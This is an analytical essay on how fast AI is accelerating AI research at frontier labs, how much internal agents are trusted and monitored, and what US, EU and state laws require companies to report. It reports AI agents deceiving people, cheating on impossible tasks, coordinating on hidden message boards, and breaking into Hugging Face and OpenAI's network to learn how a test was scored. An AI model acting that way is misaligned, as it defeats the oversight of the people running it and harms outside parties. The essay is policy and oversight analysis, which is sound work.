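Rush's discounts seem no less reasonable than Kwa's, so the code figures by themselves support an uplift of roughly 1.5 to 3 for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could easily narrow this range. For example, it could have a model strip every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and compare how much is left. It could also report what share of their time researchers now spend coding, which would help to estimate the elasticity.

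### What staff surveys can establish

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so asking researchers is unreliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers brought tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Inexperience with the tools explains part of the slowdown, and the models of that time were much weaker, so the result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now.

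The gap between believed and actual speed is more relevant, because it is an overestimate by a factor of about 1.4. Someone making the same error would report a true uplift of 2.8 as 4. But Anthropic's staff know the tools far better, and may well make a smaller error or a different one.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the level of risk.

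The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

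The survey's framing may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Respondents read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. Four of the five then gave answers below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

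METR also objected to asking about replacing researchers, because AI could greatly speed up research well before it can replace a researcher. For instance, it could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Even a perfectly conducted survey about replacement would therefore have missed much of the risk.

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, mainly because of evidence from outside the survey. METR had run its own tests, and the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a scientific field. Evidence from public use exists only for released models, so while a company keeps a model internal, a flawed staff survey may be most of the evidence outsiders get.

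METR has since had trouble repeating its trial. According to Kwa, too many developers now prefer to work with AI for METR to randomly assign some of them to work without it. METR ran a survey instead, a method that METR (2026) describes as flawed but useful. METR asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, because the two can differ. Kwa reports that participants, a broad mix of engineers and researchers, put their uplift at around 2. These figures are self-reported, so the old bias may remain.

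### How much uplift would double the pace of progress

Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI doubling the overall pace of progress would count as a dramatic acceleration. In its system card for Mythos Preview, the company judged that it was "well short" of this, even though staff reported a fourfold uplift. It estimated that a doubling would require "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which, read literally, means about fortyfold.

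Redwood Research thinks that about 5 would do. Its estimate has two steps. Better algorithms come from labour and from computing power for experiments, so the author models the pace of algorithmic research as

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithmic research goes 4^0.55 = 2.15 times as fast. But only about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Overall progress therefore goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = 1.77 times as fast, which the post rounds to 1.75. To double the speed of overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. According to the post, they would have to work about 8 times as fast under the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

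The uplift needed to double the pace depends heavily on the exponent for labour, which nobody has measured well. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7, and 21 if it is 0.3. Anthropic's figure of 40 would require an exponent of about 0.25, just below Redwood's range.

A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic may not have believed the figure of 4, and may have meant only that the pace would double when its loosely worded poll returned something like 40. If the true uplift was about 1.55, ten times that is 15.5, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.33. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore be about what the poll measured. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic did not publish enough for anyone to tell. The answer matters a great deal, because the author would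 have halved his median estimate of the time until AI matches human researchers in AI research, from five years to two and a half, if he had believed the true uplift was 4.

Kwa points out that a threshold for acceleration due to AI does not count the growth of computing power. The computing power available for research roughly triples every year, which multiplies research effort by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 annually if Redwood Research's exponents are right. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast as now, but AI labour alone would have only just doubled its speed.

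A single exponent for labour also doesn't distinguish running experiments from choosing them. If AI speeds up only the running, choosing becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to choose, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly. It showed Claude the work up to that point, asked for the next step, and had another Claude model judge the result. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

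In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Both findings are consistent with AI helping a lot with well-specified work and much less with research as a whole.

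Estimates of the pace of AI research rose during 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, and tentatively attributes most of it to AI.

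If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's April statement seems too reassuring, because it would imply that uplift rose tenfold in half a year, which is hard to believe. Redwood Research's conversion is more plausible. It would require an uplift of 4 or 5 by October, which is more than Kwa estimated for the spring but conceivable given how fast the models improved. But METR's range starts at 1.1, and a speed-up that small would require hardly any uplift.

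The choice of measure adds further uncertainty. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. AI could therefore speed up one stage much more than the other, and measures of the two stages would then show different rates of progress.

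## How much AI agents inside the companies are allowed to do alone

Delegation, or how much AI agents are allowed to decide alone, is separate from the share of research done by AI. A company could have AI do most of its research while people still make every important decision, or it could use far fewer agents and let them decide a great deal. Delegation is also harder to measure, because it has several components.

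### What could be counted

One component is reach, the set of systems that an agent can read or change. A coding agent might see only one project's code, or it might have access to the training cluster, the weights of unreleased models and the open internet. A company could count how many of its agents have each kind of access, but it would need to include what they can reach in practice as well as what its policy allows, since the two can differ a lot.

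It also matters how long an agent runs before a person looks at its work. A mistake does little damage if someone checks every ten minutes, but after a weekend without checks, hundreds of later steps may depend on it. Sub-agents make this time harder to measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that hand dozens of separate tasks to other agents, so a person who checks on the first agent may see only a summary of what the others did.

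A company could also measure the share of actions that are reviewed, and whether a person or another model reviews them. The number of approvals is a poor substitute, because people approve almost everything. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, reports that Anthropic published approval figures for its coding product, Claude Code, along with a trial of 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of the agents' requests for permission. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic's own engineers may be more careful than these users, but the results suggest that a company could replace human approval of each action with automated checks, which by definition increases delegation, and catch more dangerous actions.

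Finally, the decisions themselves, such as merging code, starting training runs and choosing experiments, shouldn't all count equally. Engineers can usually undo a bad merge, whereas a training run uses a lot of expensive computing power and shapes a model that may do the next round of research. A company could delegate 99% of its decisions to AI agents and still have people make all the important ones.

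### Heavy use and heavy delegation

OpenAI's figures show how fast the use of agents can grow. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

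These figures also imply a limit on how closely people can supervise agents. If OpenAI's researchers spent all their working time checking on agents, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work (60/3.1). If they spent a quarter of their time on it, they would have just under five. As agent hours per researcher hour rise, people have to skim, check a sample or let other models do the reviewing. Heavy use can therefore lead to heavy delegation without anyone deciding that it should. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to delegate more too.

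Heavy use of AI agents matters mainly for the surge scenario, which depends mostly on how much useful research gets done, regardless of who approves it. Letting agents do a lot without approval matters more for the two scenarios in which humans lose control or an agent does covert harm, because it affects how much can go wrong before someone checks.

The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, because having people approve every step would eventually limit the pace of research, so a very large surge would probably require heavy delegation too. If a company's use of AI agents kept growing while people still made the important decisions, and made them well, that would be some evidence against all three dangerous scenarios.

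OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a very small share of the text in August, although every category had grown since January, notably technical help and the monitoring of training and test runs. This is weak evidence about who decides, because choosing an experiment may take one sentence, while coding it may take thousands of lines. A count of the experiments that agents proposed and started without a person changing the plan would be more informative.

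OpenAI found that, among its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened in more than half. This is closer to a measure of delegation, but it does not show whether anyone read the results afterwards. It also does not give the time between human checks, because the hours measure how long a person would take, not how long the agent worked.

### Anthropic's oversight figures

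In September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of what it describes as its ability to oversee and intervene in the actions that agents take on its systems, along with an estimate that AI led 26% of its research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures, which come from two monitoring systems, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

One system checks an action before the agent carries it out, and can block or change it. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that this system had blocked about 0.002% of actions, or one in 47,000. The other system looks at what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further inspection, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer.

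So people look at about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and automated systems presumably handle the rest. The share of all transcripts that people review is less clear. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic flags one or two in every thousand units of agent activity. If a unit is a transcript, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and human reviewers see one in every one to two million. But a billion decisions a month would then come to only two to five per transcript, which seems far too few for agents that can work for hours. The two systems probably cover different agents or count different things. Engineers also see a lot of agents' work while doing their jobs, so people review more than these 50 transcripts.

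The block rate is hard to interpret without knowing what share of dangerous actions the system catches. One block in 47,000 might mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the system misses much of what they try. A billion decisions at that rate give about 21,000 blocks. If all of them were justified and the system catches 90% of dangerous actions, about 2,300 got through in August. If it catches half, about 21,000 did. Anthropic could estimate the share by planting actions it knows are dangerous, much as Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in code. It would also help to know how many blocks were false alarms, and what the human reviewers found in their 50 transcripts a week.

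These figures cover only one part of delegation, the review of actions. They leave out which systems agents can reach, how long agents run between human checks, and who starts a training run. Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research adds a little detail. In the work that Claude led, people gave high-level instructions and supervised, and Claude did none of the measured research fully autonomously. Figures for one month also can't show whether oversight is keeping up with the agents. Outsiders could start to judge that if Anthropic published the same figures every quarter, with a catch rate.

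### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not the models behind them were ever released.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with public sources, incidents the companies had reported to it privately, and its own tests, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges.

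The central question was whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without any human knowing. METR divided this question into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

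Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The evidence that agents have a motive to start a rogue deployment is therefore rather indirect. An agent that cheats on a task might start one if that helped it cheat, but this is different from wanting to escape human control.

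The models still had to reason in words to solve hard problems, so reading their reasoning was likely to reveal a harmful plan. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality and were not fully reliable, but they had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The second finding depends partly on the agents' weaknesses, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

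The companies had considerable influence over what the public could read. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

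But a company could redact or anonymise anything non-public about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. (In its later assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.) A company could also leave the pilot without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

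METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it leaves out much of what outsiders would want to know about delegation. METR learned how each company used and monitored its agents, but the public still cannot tell which company gives its agents the most freedom.

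### How the Hugging Face incident became public

Outsiders sometimes learn how internal agents behave through incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents. These agents were in training runs and security tests, not doing research delegated by OpenAI, and OpenAI had meant to keep many of them isolated from the internet and from each other. A count of the permissions given to OpenAI's research agents would therefore not have included them.

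OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a message for other agents | No sign that anyone noticed |
| Late May | Agents used an improvised message board and reached the internet | One team inside OpenAI saw some of this |
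| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | The leaders responding did not know of the message board |
| 8–13 July | Agents in a security test set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it made the connection to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security team |
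| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI staff first noticed the behaviour about eight weeks before the company's public statement. Most of that delay was within OpenAI, where the team that had noticed the behaviour and the people handling the July outage did not have the same information. OpenAI told the public within a day of linking its agents to the break-in.

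Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then, without knowing which model was behind it or who was running the model, according to the blog of ElcomSoft, a software company. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. The alert on 19 July was indeed internal, but it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's statement did not mention the message boards or the events of May and June, which the company described in August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and in its full report.

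After Hugging Face shut them out, the agents worked their way into OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster. As far as the published accounts show, this intrusion harmed nobody outside the company, and the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to describe it. It is unclear whether or when the public would have heard about the agents if they had not also harmed an outside company.

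OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

The investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those in the attack were running an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and it estimated that the agents in them had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The transcripts are therefore strong evidence for the overall account of what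 the agents did.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had been given impossible tasks and hoped to cheat. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. This fits the pattern of overreach in the *Frontier Risk Report* better than it fits a long-term plan to gain power.

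METR could not establish the extent of the problem. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's network. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those questions matter more for the catastrophe scenarios than the details of this attack. METR could not test the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used that model.

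There was also too much material for three people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making errors and describing malicious behaviour too charitably. They didn't notice any deliberate lying, but weren't confident that they would have. They also acknowledged that some of their judgement calls were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

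OpenAI responded by restricting what agents could reach. On 20 July it temporarily shut down the service that ran the isolated environments used in training, and later restored it with tighter limits. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted the new Astra model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. So restricting its most capable model left little hardware idle, although the figures don't show how much this slowed research.

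This is some evidence for the steady-progress scenario, because OpenAI responded while the harm was still limited. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders knew the corrections had worked, but METR's investigation did not cover them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. With a complete log, outsiders could at least see whether similar incidents became rarer after a company said it had fixed the cause.

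## What the law requires companies to report, and to whom

California requires AI companies to report some safety incidents. The state considered the break-in at Hugging Face below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Even so, the California law deals with internal use more explicitly than most AI rules, which usually start to apply when a company releases a model.

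### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

When a large developer deploys a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks. The law defines deployment as making a model "available to a third party", so internal use doesn't count. Neither does access for outside evaluators. Under this definition, Anthropic had to publish a summary for Mythos Preview when partners got the model in April, but not while only staff and testers had it. OpenAI never had to publish one for the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

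Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and these two duties do cover internal use. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

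The other duty is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" the company makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company specifies.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This list does not include AI research automation, so a company could write an adequate summary without stating how capable its best model is, how much of the research AI does or how fast progress has become. *Trust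 but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, acknowledges that California still needs a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

Very few people will read the summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports and lets officials share those reports with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no equivalent provisions for the summaries. From 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the report does not have to cover the summaries.

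### Which incidents count in California

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This kind is the most relevant to a misaligned agent working covertly, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

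The Hugging Face break-in fell short of this definition, since it caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network comes closer to the fourth kind, but someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgement first, so a developer that caught an agent tampering with a safety test could conclude in good faith that the episode was too minor to report.

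Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under these rules, of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may be more useful than the size of the fines suggests, because it makes voluntary promises legally binding. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

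California has also acted on the incidents themselves. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes a demand for information, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports a lawsuit in which the state blames the Hugging Face hack on a lack of safeguards. The suit is unlikely to be based on a failure to report the hack, since the state had already judged it to be below SB 53's reporting threshold.

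The rules may soon change. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The agencies' recommendations, which were to cover expanded incident reporting, were due on 16 November (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

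### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act with lawmakers before signing it in December 2025, then signed an amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one that closely follows SB 53. Its size thresholds and its definitions of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are essentially the same as SB 53's, so internal use again requires confidential summaries but no public report.

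Most of the differences give more power to the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to inform the state. The office can also share the summaries with other government bodies.

Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The second condition makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by not reaching a conclusion. It might matter in a case like OpenAI's, where one team had seen the agents' message board weeks before the people handling the July outage knew of it. A court would still have to decide when a company has learned what one of its teams knows.

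Large developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They have to name their main owners and renew the registration every two years. The public will see a list of registered companies but not a list of their models. The penalty for violating the reporting rules is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

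The most important difference may be that the office can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could presumably use this power to ask for figures on AI research automation or agents' permissions without a new law. From 2028, its annual report must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could anonymise and publish some of what it learns from the summaries. But the act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and a developer could argue that this excludes an unreleased model in a Californian data centre.

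Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the duties to disclose information to the state, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

### The European Union

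It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer only uses internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that it usually does. The Act applies when someone puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use". An internal coding agent counts as an AI system because it combines a model with tools and access to the company's infrastructure.

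The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, begin when a company places a model on the market. But Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. An internal agent could therefore bring its underlying model under the rules. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper think commercial work on the next model would not qualify.

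This argument applies only to systems that a company uses in the EU, and a developer could run its research agents entirely in the United States. Recital 97 also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Building the next commercial model seems essential to providing a product, so I don't expect the exception to cover it, but a company could argue otherwise.

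The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds detail for the most capable models. Signatories must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and report serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model. They must also give regulators a framework describing their general approach and, for each model on the market, a detailed Model Report with test results. They must update the Model Report when a change such as "access to additional tools" materially undermines their earlier case that the model is safe.

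Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal models, regulators mainly receive the framework, because developers have to submit a Model Report only when they place a model on the market. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as being on the market, its developer should have to submit a Model Report too. Maheshwari and colleagues treat internal-use risk reports as a requirement of the Code. Until regulators or courts settle the point, a developer can argue that it only has to send the framework. The public will probably see even less, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

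### The US federal government

Federal policy relies on developers voluntarily giving the government access to models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) summarises President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which told agencies to design a framework for developers of frontier models. Agencies would use classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to decide which models to cover. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

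The 30 days are counted back from release, so the framework covers only the end of a model's internal use. Anthropic staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners did. If the framework had existed then, the government's access could have begun 12 days after the staff's. For a model that the company never plans to release, the period would not begin. The benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, so they could also miss a model that is very useful for AI research but not unusually good at hacking.

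On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, despite the disclaimer. But export controls restrict who may receive a technology. They can lengthen the release lag without requiring the company to report anything about its own use of the model.

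Outsiders know little about how the Trump administration's AI testing framework operates. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was withholding information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Federal officials may therefore know much more about some unreleased models than the public can tell.

The state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting state AI laws, including California's.

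### What securities law adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business and main risks. The statement becomes public before the sale, unlike the confidential summaries in California, and investors can sue over material errors or misleading omissions.

This is how the public got Anthropic's latest figures on AI-written code, and learned in November that the company considered that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. None of the state laws specifically requires a company to publish either. Once a company is listed, it must also file quarterly and annual reports and promptly disclose certain events, including cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors.

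The legal test for filings to investors is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. If an AI agent disabled a monitor for an afternoon, the incident might matter a great deal to people worried about loss of control but hardly affect the share price. Companies also have reason to choose flattering measures of fast AI-driven progress, because it attracts investors, and to describe the dangers in general terms that protect them from lawsuits. Filings are therefore better evidence that a company uses AI heavily than that it controls its agents well.

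Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are already listed, so they have these continuing duties. But they earn most of their money from advertising, so a fact about their internal models is less likely to be material than it would be at Anthropic. A developer that stays private does not have to make these filings.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that no company document contains, and SB 53 protects some of those who do. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can sue, and if they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send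 monthly updates to the person who used it.

SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly, as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to late amendments. An engineer who works with AI agents all day, and is well placed to notice that nobody checks the agents' code any more, may fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but protection is less certain for reporting a dangerous practice that breaks no law.

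The act protects whistleblowers who report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not those who go to journalists. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an annual anonymised report from the attorney general, starting in 2027. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, while the Illinois law has whistleblower duties that take effect in January 2027.

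Under securities law, anyone who suspects that a company has misled investors can also report it to the SEC, which pays rewards in some large cases. This could cover an engineer who thinks that a filing misstates how well the company oversees its agents, but not one who is worried about something the company never had to disclose.

### How well the gaps hold up

Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026 that the rules on internal use have unclear scope, rely on assessments that fall behind fast-changing systems, and leave regulators dependent on what companies tell them. The legal texts mostly support these criticisms, though the problem with scope is partly different from the one they describe.

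Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York defines "extensively", which they treat as the threshold for regulating internal use. But the word appears only in the list of things a framework must describe, and the duty to send summaries applies to internal use of any extent. The phrase "any assessment" is a bigger problem, because neither law directly specifies how often or how thoroughly a company must assess internal use. Each company sets those requirements itself, in its own framework.

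The revenue threshold creates another gap. A company could have a very capable model but no revenue if it used its models only for research. It would not have to produce a framework or summaries unless its affiliates' revenue exceeded the threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for not reporting them apply only to large developers.

The objection about timing is convincing. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, agents can handle tasks 1.8 times as long by the end of a three-month reporting period as at its start. A company that reports every three months could also start using a model like Mythos Preview internally and announce it six weeks later, between two summaries. The EU's requirement to update after material changes suits such models better. But the developer decides what is material, and a long series of small changes might never trigger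 an update.

*Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to check companies' claims, whereas Kwon and Casper find no independent means of doing so. The law's text supports Kwon and Casper, since it does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a company's systems or demand the full assessment behind a summary. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but enforcing the ban depends on someone discovering that a statement is false.

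The attorney general's subpoena shows that the state can demand more once it knows what to ask about. But the break-in was already public, and a purely internal incident might never prompt a subpoena. Trade secrets are an obstacle to closer inspection, but Kwon and Casper note that other industries have overcome it. Nuclear plants, for example, have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

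The table compares what each regime gives governments and the public about models in internal use.

| Regime | What governments learn | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, usually every three months; critical incidents within 15 days; some employees' reports | The company's framework; risk summaries once it deploys a model; anonymised annual reports from 2027 |
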